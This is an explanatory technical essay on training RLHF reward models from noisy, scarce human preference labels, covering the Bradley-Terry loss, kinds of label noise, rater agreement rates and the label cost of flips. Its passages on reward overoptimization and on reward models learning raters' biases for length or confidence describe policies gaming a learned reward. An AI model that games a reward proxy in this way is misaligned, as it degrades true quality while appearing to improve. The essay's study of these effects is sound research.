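# Reward models from noisy and scarce human preference labels: how much noise they tolerate and how few labels they need

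## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it where no test or formula settles whether an answer is good, as with the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a letter. Human raters mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Developers then use the scores to train a separate model, the policy, which writes the responses.

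The labels are the weak point because raters contradict each other and sometimes themselves, and their time is expensive. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is discarded. This raises the questions of how many labels can be wrong before the reward model stops being useful, and how few are enough to start one. The answers depend on what counts as a wrong label and what a useful reward model has to do, and both vary from study to study.

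### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Lambert gave two chat models the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One wrote regular rhymed couplets, and the other wrote looser verse with a joke about a three-second memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so a rater has to choose between them.

The form of the question affects the answer. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, while Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response, so a faint preference and a strong one enter training as the same label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early demonstration of the method on Atari games and simulated robots, kept a little more information. It stored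 a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's first instruction-following models, InstructGPT, saved time by having raters rank between four and nine responses at once, since one ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts words, has been replaced by a small layer that outputs a single number. It scores each poem separately, along with the prompt. If the rater picked the rhymed poem but its score is not clearly higher, training adjusts the model's weights to raise that score relative to the other poem's. Training repeats this for each comparison in the dataset, which may contain tens of thousands.

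The policy then writes new poems, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring ones. Raters don't need to see the new poems. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model learned from the labels, including mistakes.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Most reward models use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

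P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The model's predictions likewise depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so a raw score of 4.2 means nothing by itself.

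Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single comparison this amounts to minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert derives the loss by first writing the probability of the recorded choice as exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected))). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(chosen)) gives σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

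When the reward model scores the better response one point higher than the other, the loss is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31 if the label is correct and −log σ(−1) ≈ 1.31 if it is reversed.

| Gap in favour of the better response | Predicted chance that a rater prefers it | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

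The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the scores. At a score gap of 1, the slope is 0.27 for a correct label, which pushes the two scores apart, and 0.73 for a flipped label, which pushes them together about 2.7 times as hard. At a gap of 3, the ratio is about 20. A wrong label therefore has the most effect when the reward model is already confident and right. The imbalance shrinks as the gap closes, so a minority of random flips tends to keep the scores close together without necessarily reversing their order.

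*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four strong assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference between rewards counts, and it doesn't matter which rater gave the label. All four often fail in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the formula only as a local approximation that gives a simple loss. That seems fair, but the loss doesn't separately account for the ways real raters depart from the formula, so all of these departures reach the reward model as noise.

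### Four things called noise

The simplest kind of label noise is a careless mistake, as when a rater means to choose the rhymed poem but clicks on the other. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes this sort of random disagreement to passing states such as inattention or fatigue. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors, where the rater did not follow the instructions, from ambiguities, where the instructions did not determine the answer. Retraining or filtering raters helps with errors, but ambiguities call for better instructions. Careless mistakes also happen on easy pairs, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the chance of a wrong choice shrinks toward zero as the gap between the two rewards grows. Christiano and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they built a constant rate of random answers into their reward model.

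People label near-ties inconsistently even when they make no mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same side in 17 of the 29 cases they had first marked "slightly better", or 59%, against 74% of the "much better" ones. The sample is tiny, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, because a small difference in reward puts the probability of choosing either side close to 50%.

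Near-ties alone can give a dataset many "wrong" labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, replaced the human rater with a large reward model. Researchers call this stand-in a gold reward model because the experiment treats its scores as the truth, which makes it possible to count errors exactly. They drew labels at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of 300,000 labels favored the response with the lower gold score, even though the simulated rater made no errors beyond the randomness in the formula. The exact share depends on how widely the gold scores spread, and many of these flips matter little because the two responses are nearly equal.

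Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of responses on which raters disagreed. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. A rater who wants advice and a rater who wants a quick answer can permanently disagree about which response is better. The paper found that length, complexity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements in two datasets. As *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, major public preference datasets hold either one rater's label or a single consensus label, so a genuine difference in preference can't be distinguished from an error.

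The fourth kind, systematic error, depends on features of the responses and biases many labels in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Collecting more labels from raters with this habit does not help. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a shared preference for confident prose is a consistent pattern, so the reward model learns it and scores confidence as if it were quality. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn the systematic part.

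Some of these kinds of noise are much easier to simulate than others. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, define a noisy label as one that contradicts the gold reward model, and they simulate three types. The first flips labels at a fixed rate, which resembles carelessness. The second samples labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a setting that controls how erratic the choices are, which resembles near-ties. The third adds random error to the gold scores before comparing them, as when an imperfect reward model does the labelling. None of the three simulates groups of raters with stable, differing tastes, or a bias that all raters share. An older robotics benchmark, B-Pref, included a "myopic" rater who judges only the last part of a clip, which is closer to systematic error, but Gao, Alon and Metzler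 left it out as unrealistic for text. Experiments with these types of simulated noise therefore mainly test the effects of carelessness and near-ties.

### Flip rate and random replacement rate

Studies also measure noise in two ways, so the same percentage can mean very different amounts of label error. The flip rate, e, is the share of comparisons whose recorded winner is wrong. The random replacement rate is the share of labels replaced with the result of a coin toss.

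Replacing a two-way label with a random one changes it half the time, so the flip rate is half the replacement rate. For example, if 500 of 1,000 correct labels are replaced with coin tosses, about 250 of the tosses will match the original label and about 250 will be wrong, which is a flip rate of 25%. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random, which corresponds to a flip rate of 5%. Replacing every label gives a flip rate of e = 50%, at which the labels carry no information.

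Noise percentages are likely to be confused because research on image classification usually adds noise by replacing some labels with random ones. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) notes this, then defines its own noise as swapping the chosen and rejected responses with probability p. With ten image classes, a random label is wrong nine times in ten, so replacing half the labels makes 45% of them wrong. A result about "50% noise" in image labels therefore does not carry over to comparisons with 50% noise.

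When experimenters deliberately flip labels that came from people, some of the flips correct labels that were already wrong, so the final error rate is lower than the sum of the original error rate and the flip rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong to begin with and an experimenter flips a random 30% of the set, the final error rate is 0.20 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 38%. The experimenter knows the flip rate exactly but can only estimate the original error rate.

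### Three standards of usefulness

At a minimum, a reward model should rank responses better than chance. The usual measure is reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and chance is 50%. The held-out labels are also noisy, which lowers the measured accuracy. If a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that ranks 85% of pairs correctly will appear to score about 68%. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want a good policy and accuracy measures only how well the reward model classifies preferences.

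A more demanding standard is that the reward model improve a policy. The measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained policy's response to a baseline's. Gao, Alon and Metzler use the model before preference training as the baseline and a gold reward model as the judge, so a win rate of 50% means that training brought no improvement. They train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself, replacing the reward with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. A flipped label therefore affects the policy directly.

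The most demanding standard is that the reward model withstand strong optimization. A simple way to optimize against it is best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. At N = 2, the reward model only has to pick the better of two ordinary responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tried values of N up to 60,000. With that many samples, a rare response that the reward model badly overrates will get the highest score, so a reward model that does well on ordinary pairs can still fail.

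Researchers measure how far optimization has gone by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how much the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on labels from a gold reward model and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence grew. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the trained reward model's score kept rising. Overoptimization starts at the point past which a higher reward-model score means lower true quality. For best-of-N they fitted the gold score with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so for a given α, a smaller β allows more optimization before the gold score falls.

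Random error in the scores explains only part of this. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real and half is noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that such noise reduces the gain but cannot turn it into a loss. Their gold scores did fall, so some of the errors must have been of another kind. The amount of data also matters. Aouad and colleagues derive that the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles it.

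## How often human raters agree with each other and with themselves

The true flip rate of a human preference dataset is unknown because there are no known correct labels to compare against. Researchers can still measure how often two people shown the same pair of responses pick the same one. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. In the main studies of language-model responses, raters agree about 60% to 80% of the time. The rate depends a good deal on who the raters are and whether they may call a tie.

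### Agreement between two people

For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Similar labeling had gone poorly in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where labelers choosing among four options picked the same one as an author only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The summarization team therefore trained its labelers on a shared set of comparisons, told them which summary the researchers had picked and why, and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

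These labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries from one small model. The researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of such pairs, and two labelers agreed on 72% of the training data. These rates exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent. Researchers agreed with each other less often on harder comparisons, about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. They agreed on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, but those answers were no longer independent.

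*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports similar rates for a much wider range of prompts. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a held-out group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. The held-out labelers did not take the screening test, so screening did not obviously increase agreement.

Anthropic reported lower agreement than OpenAI. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. Anthropic had judged its most prolific workers mainly by how well they wrote in their conversations with the AI, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone by agreement. Selection probably explains part of the gap, but open-ended dialogue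 may also be harder to judge than short summaries.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers separately which response was more helpful and which was safer, and they agreed 69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively. Agreement fell to 61.7% when a single label had to cover both, because raters differed in how they weighed helpfulness against safety.

The highest agreement rate here comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which tested whether language models can replace human judges. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions, two people agreed 81% of the time excluding ties, and 63% of the time with ties apparently counted as a third possible answer. Excluding ties cut the number of votes from 721 to 479, presumably removing votes on the closest pairs. The paper has no matching figure for Chatbot Arena, a website where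 each visitor votes on their own conversation.

### Converting agreement into error

An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate, but a simple model connects the two. Suppose that two raters each pick the wrong response with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

Solving for the error rate gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

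For 73% agreement the square root is about 0.68, so e is about 16%. For 63% agreement, e is about 24.5%.

| Study | Raters | Ties | Agreement | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labelers | Left out | 72% | 17% |
| | Labeler and researcher | Left out | 77% | 13% |
| | Two researchers | Left out | 73% | 16% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two training labelers | Unclear | 72.6% | 16% |
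| | Two held-out labelers | Unclear | 77.3% | 13% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researcher and crowdworker | No tie option | 63% | 24.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers, helpfulness only | Unclear | 69.0% | 19% |
| | Two crowdworkers, safety only | Unclear | 66.5% | 21% |
| | Two crowdworkers, one overall label | Unclear | 61.7% | 26% |
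| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Two people | Left out | 81% | 11% |
| | Two people | Counted | 63% | Does not apply |

A single rater's implied error rate is well below the rate at which two raters disagree, because either rater can be the one who made the error. The two rates are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues list the noise in MT-Bench's human labels as 19–37%, but these are disagreement rates, exactly 100% minus the two agreement rates. For the comparisons without ties, where raters disagreed 19% of the time, the formula puts a single rater's error at about 11%. The 37% comes from the count that seems to include ties, which allow a third answer, so the two-way formula does not fit.

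The conversion also assumes that both raters are equally accurate, which is doubtful for Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. If the researchers never made a mistake, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers' error rate was 37%. If the researchers erred 10% of the time, the crowdworkers' rate would be about 34%.

The 16% figure also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If instead 54% of pairs were pure toss-ups and raters always got the rest right, two raters would still agree 73% of the time, but each would be "wrong" on 27% of pairs. As long as there is no pair that most raters get wrong, 73% agreement is compatible with any error rate between 16% and 27%.

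The summarization study provides a rough test of whether disagreement comes mostly from independent errors or from toss-ups. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 7.5% of the time, and agreement should rise to about 78%. If all disagreement came from toss-ups, voting would not help and agreement would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the independent-error prediction, though agreement rates in this study have margins of two to four points.

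Neither voting nor agreement rates can reveal errors that raters share. Suppose the typical rater prefers the worse response on 10% of pairs, perhaps because it is longer, and each rater has a 16% chance of departing at random from the typical choice on any pair. Two raters still agree 73% of the time, but about 23% of their labels are wrong.

Researchers can detect some of this error when they know which response ought to win. In the summarization study, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the versions. They preferred the edited summary 84.1% of the time, but only 76.4% when the edit had made it shorter. The larger reward model scored the edited summary higher nearly as often overall (82.8%), but only 62.6% of the time when it was shorter. The reward model was trained on labels from such people, and it amplified their mild preference for length.

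### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Noisy test labels also limit a reward model's measured accuracy. A perfect reward model matches a rater whenever the rater is right, so its measured accuracy is 1 − e, where e is the rater's error rate. This is 84% if e is 16%, and about 75% if e is 24.5%. If the errors fall mostly on pairs that split raters about evenly, the ceiling drops toward the agreement rate.

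A good reward model can agree with a human rater more often than two raters agree with each other, though people often treat the agreement between raters as the limit. Two raters who each err 16% of the time agree on only 73% of pairs, because both make errors. A flawless reward model would match either of them 84% of the time. A model that matches a rater only 73% of the time is about as accurate as one rater.

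For a reward model with true accuracy a, measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Rearranging gives

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

On news articles, the summarization study's larger reward model matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labelers matched each other 66.9% of the time. Those figures imply a labeler error rate e of about 21% and a true accuracy of about 78% for the reward model, against 79% for a labeler. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, more than people agreed with each other. Correcting for labeler error in the same way gives GPT-4 a true accuracy of about 94%.

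This last figure is probably too generous. The correction assumes that GPT-4's mistakes are independent of the raters', but a judge that favors long answers, as people do, will agree with them on pairs where both are wrong. Similarly, if a reward model scores above 1 − e, either the labels it is scored against are cleaner than estimated or it has learned to predict the raters' errors.

Using several raters per test pair raises the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. With an error rate e of 17%, a majority of three independent raters is right about 92% of the time, against 83% for one rater. The summarization team usually collected only one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible.

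### Why raters disagree

The formula counts every disagreement as a rater's error. Zhang and colleagues questioned this by reading disagreements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

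The researchers developed ten categories of cause from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
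| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row clearly involves right and wrong answers, and even there the raters may have noticed the same error but weighed it differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. If so, an e of 16% includes many raters who correctly reported what they liked, and pooling their votes averages the preferences of people who want different things.

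The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. The definition of a diverging pair excludes cases where every rater had at most a slight preference, and these include many of the near-ties where people are most likely to change their minds. Responses also differ in length on many pairs where raters agree, so a length difference in a diverging pair does not prove that length caused the disagreement. Nobody asked the raters to judge the pairs again, which would have shown whether their tastes were stable.

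Reward models' scores mostly don't reflect these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and found similar score gaps on pairs where raters diverged and pairs where they agreed. The gaps were similar even when they trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. A large score gap is therefore weak evidence that people agree about a pair.

For some datasets, agreement is reported as weighted kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more than small ones. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2's scores. The formula above can't be applied to kappa, because kappa also depends on how strongly raters preferred one side.

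Filtering out disagreements can also raise kappa substantially. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters directly compare each pair of HelpSteer2's responses, with no option to call the two equal. The raw kappa was 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22% whose average preference was near zero raised it to 0.878. The final kappa is high mostly because the disagreements were removed, so it is weak evidence of how reliable one rater is, though the filtered labels may make good training data.

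Agreement can also be low when people rate responses instead of comparing them. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, 468 online workers rated 900 responses. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320 on a similar coefficient. The language model o3 reached 0.583 against the workers' average, so it predicted their collective view better than a typical worker did.

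### The same rater twice

Asking one person the same question twice separates wavering from differences in taste, because people with different but stable tastes disagree with each other but still agree with themselves. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 59% of their slight preferences and 74% of their strong ones, which is no higher than typical rates of agreement between different people. If those figures are accurate, much of the disagreement between raters is wavering, which is hard to reconcile with the view that most of it is taste. But the sample was small, so the 59% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

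Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked how consistently people scored similar exchanges in two larger datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people gave scores from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between responses. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same reply to a greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers examined 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly identical exchanges and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to report.

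PluriHarms asked raters how harmful prompts were, and the wording affected their scores. In 17% of cases, the same rater's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If the errors were symmetric, removing the noisiest raters should not steadily raise the average harm score. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

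That doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent and raise the average, so such raters may account for part of the 13-point gap. Removing people from a small panel at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues don't settle whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that the errors left in a harm dataset cancel out.

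### Counting errors with a classifier

Most comparisons have only one label, so researchers sometimes estimate label errors without a second rater. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Cleanlab, an open-source tool, before testing a new training method. Cleanlab uses a classifier's predictions on examples it wasn't trained on, and flags a label when the classifier is confident enough in a different one.

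The tool flagged 39% of samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset, and 48% in SHP, a dataset of human preferences from Stanford. In HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, it flagged 3.6%. Pan and colleagues call these percentages estimated noise ratios, but they measure how often a classifier's prediction differs from the label, and either one can be wrong. A weak classifier will flag correct labels, and one that has learned the raters' shared bias will miss the errors that bias causes.

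For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, about twice the dataset's 161,000 training pairs, so they apparently labelled each response separately as good or bad depending on whether it won its comparison. This creates a further problem, because a bad response that beats a worse one is labelled good, and a good response that loses to a better one is labelled bad. Suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same range of quality, and every comparison is correct. Half of the pairs will have both responses above the median or both below it, and in each of those pairs one response gets a label that contradicts its quality. A perfect judge of single responses would then disagree with 25% of the labels. If some prompts tend to get better answers than others, the share is higher.

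The agreement data also make 39% look too high as an error rate. If researchers made no mistakes, Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers would imply that 37% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. If researchers also made mistakes, the implied rate would be lower. It could exceed 37% only if researchers and crowdworkers shared some errors.

HelpSteer's 3.6% is no easier to interpret. Its labels are helpfulness scores that Pan and colleagues split into high and low, so a classifier can predict them from one response at a time, but predictable labels are not necessarily good. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where guessing gives 50%. Reward models trained on either HelpSteer or HH-RLHF did not score above 60%. HelpSteer is much smaller than HH-RLHF, which may have lowered its reward models'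 scores, but Cleanlab's flag rates would have been a poor guide to which dataset trains the better reward model.

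## What theory says about tolerable noise

Agreement studies imply that a single rater errs on roughly 11% to 26% of comparisons. A reward model's ability to learn from such labels depends mostly on how the errors are distributed. If every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, the model can in principle learn the right ranking even when 49% of labels are wrong, although it would need about 2,500 times as many labels as it would if they were all correct. But the model can learn the wrong ranking, however much data it gets, if the errors are concentrated on one kind of response, even at an overall error rate of 20% or less.

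### The 50% limit

Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B with probability p, and the label then flips with probability e, whatever the two responses are. A ends up as the recorded winner if the rater chose A and the label survived, or if the rater chose B and the label flipped:

P(A recorded as winner) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(A recorded as winner) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

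When the flip rate e is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so A wins most of the recorded comparisons exactly when raters mostly prefer it. If raters prefer A 60% of the time and 30% of labels flip, A still wins 54% of the recorded comparisons, and enough labels will show that it is ahead. At e = 50% every pair looks like a tie, and above 50% the ranking is reversed.

Label flips shrink the fitted reward gaps. The Bradley-Terry model infers a gap from the recorded share q as log(q / (1 − q)). With 20% flips, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a true gap of 3 becomes 1.22. However large the true gap, the fitted gap can't exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The shrinkage doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the rewards. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, so smaller rewards have the same effect as a heavier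 penalty. Lowering the penalty only partly compensates, because flips compress large gaps more than small ones. A corrected loss function can undo the compression if the developer knows the flip rate e.

Compression can even reverse the order of two responses that raters never compare directly. Suppose the true rewards are 3 for A, 2.8 for B, 1.4 for D and 0 for C, and raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. Without flipped labels, the Bradley-Terry model recovers all four rewards. With 20% of labels flipped, A's gap over C shrinks from 3 to 1.22. The gaps between B and D and between D and C each shrink from 1.4 to 0.76, so B ends up 1.52 above C and ranks above A.

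This can't happen if raters compare all pairs equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that in that case the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the others. Flipping labels at a uniform rate moves every average toward 50% by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. But real preference datasets compare only a tiny fraction of possible pairs, and a reward model has to infer the rest.

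### What flips cost in labels

Noise below 50% increases the number of labels needed. The size of the increase depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much one label tells us about a reward gap. It equals the squared slope of the recorded probability with respect to the gap, divided by the variance of the label. If noise halves the information per label, the same precision requires twice as many labels.

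For clean Bradley-Terry labels, the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p) as well. Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2e and change the variance to q(1 − q), which gives

information per label = (1 − 2e)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).

Near a tie, p and q are both close to one half, so the variance hardly changes and the information is multiplied by about (1 − 2e)². At a flip rate of e = 20%, that factor is 0.36, so the same precision takes 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many labels.

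| Flip rate | Labels needed near a tie | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 7.7 times | 30 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 32 times | 134 times |
| 45% | 100 times | 127 times | 549 times |

Clear-cut pairs need more labels because the size of a large gap has to be estimated from how rarely raters choose the worse response. At a gap of 3, they choose it only about 5% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, the worse response is recorded as the winner 23% of the time, and most of those records are flips, which give no information about the gap.

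Finding only the order of a clear-cut pair still takes few labels. For a pair with a gap of 3, a single clean label gives the correct order about 95% of the time, and a majority vote of seven labels does about as well when 20% of labels are flipped. At a gap of 0.2, the same accuracy takes roughly 270 clean labels or 750 noisy ones.

A rater error rate of 16%, which is what 73% agreement implies, would raise the number of labels needed near a tie by a factor of 2.2. Anthropic's implied rate of 24.5% would raise it by a factor of 3.8. Both factors are probably too high, because some of those errors are raters' ordinary inconsistency on near-ties, which the Bradley-Terry formula already includes in p. In practice, no one labels the same pair hundreds of times. A reward model pools labels from pairs it treats as similar, so the factors apply to the dataset only to the extent that the pooling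 works. They also describe how precisely the rewards are estimated, not how far a policy can usefully be optimized against them.

### Randomness that carries information

Some inconsistency in the labels is useful because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses can be estimated from how often each one is preferred. If A beats B 73% of the time and beats C 95% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's and 3 higher than C's. B's reward is therefore 2 higher than C's, even if B and C are never compared.

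If a rater always picked the better response, that response would win every comparison, and the data would not show how much better it was. The Bradley-Terry loss would then have no minimum, because widening the gap between the two rewards always lowers the loss further. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee a unique solution, but the sizes of the gaps then depend as much on the penalty as on the rater's choices.

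Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish this sort of uncertainty from mislabelling. Their uncertain rater chooses the better response with probability σ(gap / ω), where a larger ω means more erratic choices. At ω = 2, a gap of 3 produces an 82% preference instead of 95%, so the model fits a gap of 1.5. Every gap is halved, so their relative sizes stay the same. Mislabelling, by contrast, happens at the same rate whether the gap is large or small.

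Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can differ greatly in value. In a simulation by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of labels were wrong. Uniform flips at that rate would multiply the number of labels needed by at least nine. The simulated errors, however, came purely from Bradley-Terry randomness, so they help to show which pairs are near-ties.

### Errors that depend on the response

The 50% limit applies to each kind of pair separately, and an average over the dataset can hide a kind of pair on which most labels are wrong. Suppose that in a quarter of the pairs a confident wrong answer competes with a hesitant right one, and that raters pick the wrong answer 60% of the time. On the remaining pairs they err only 6.7% of the time. The overall error rate is

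0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 6.7% = 20%.

For the confident answers, 1 − 2e is −0.2, so the majority of recorded labels favors the worse response. With about 65 such labels, the majority is wrong 95% of the time, and more labels make a wrong majority even more likely. A reward model that can detect confidence will eventually rank 75% of all pairs correctly. It would have approached 100% if the same 20% error rate had been spread evenly across the pairs.

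Testing on more labels from the same raters would make this worse. The biased reward model matches 60% of the labels on the confident answers and 93.3% of the other labels, so its measured accuracy is 85%. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly would match only 80% of the labels, so a developer who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would pick the biased one.

The majority label for a kind of pair can be wrong only if more than half of that kind's labels are wrong, so an overall error rate of e can reverse at most 2e of the pairs. A 10% error rate can reverse up to 20% of them, and a 20% error rate can reverse up to 40%.

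The reward model also has to be able to distinguish the affected pairs from the rest. If nothing in the text set them apart, the errors would act like a uniform 20% error rate, and the model would learn the right ranking. This offers little protection when the bias concerns a feature as visible as length, which the reward model in the summarization study picked up easily.

### Deliberate corruption

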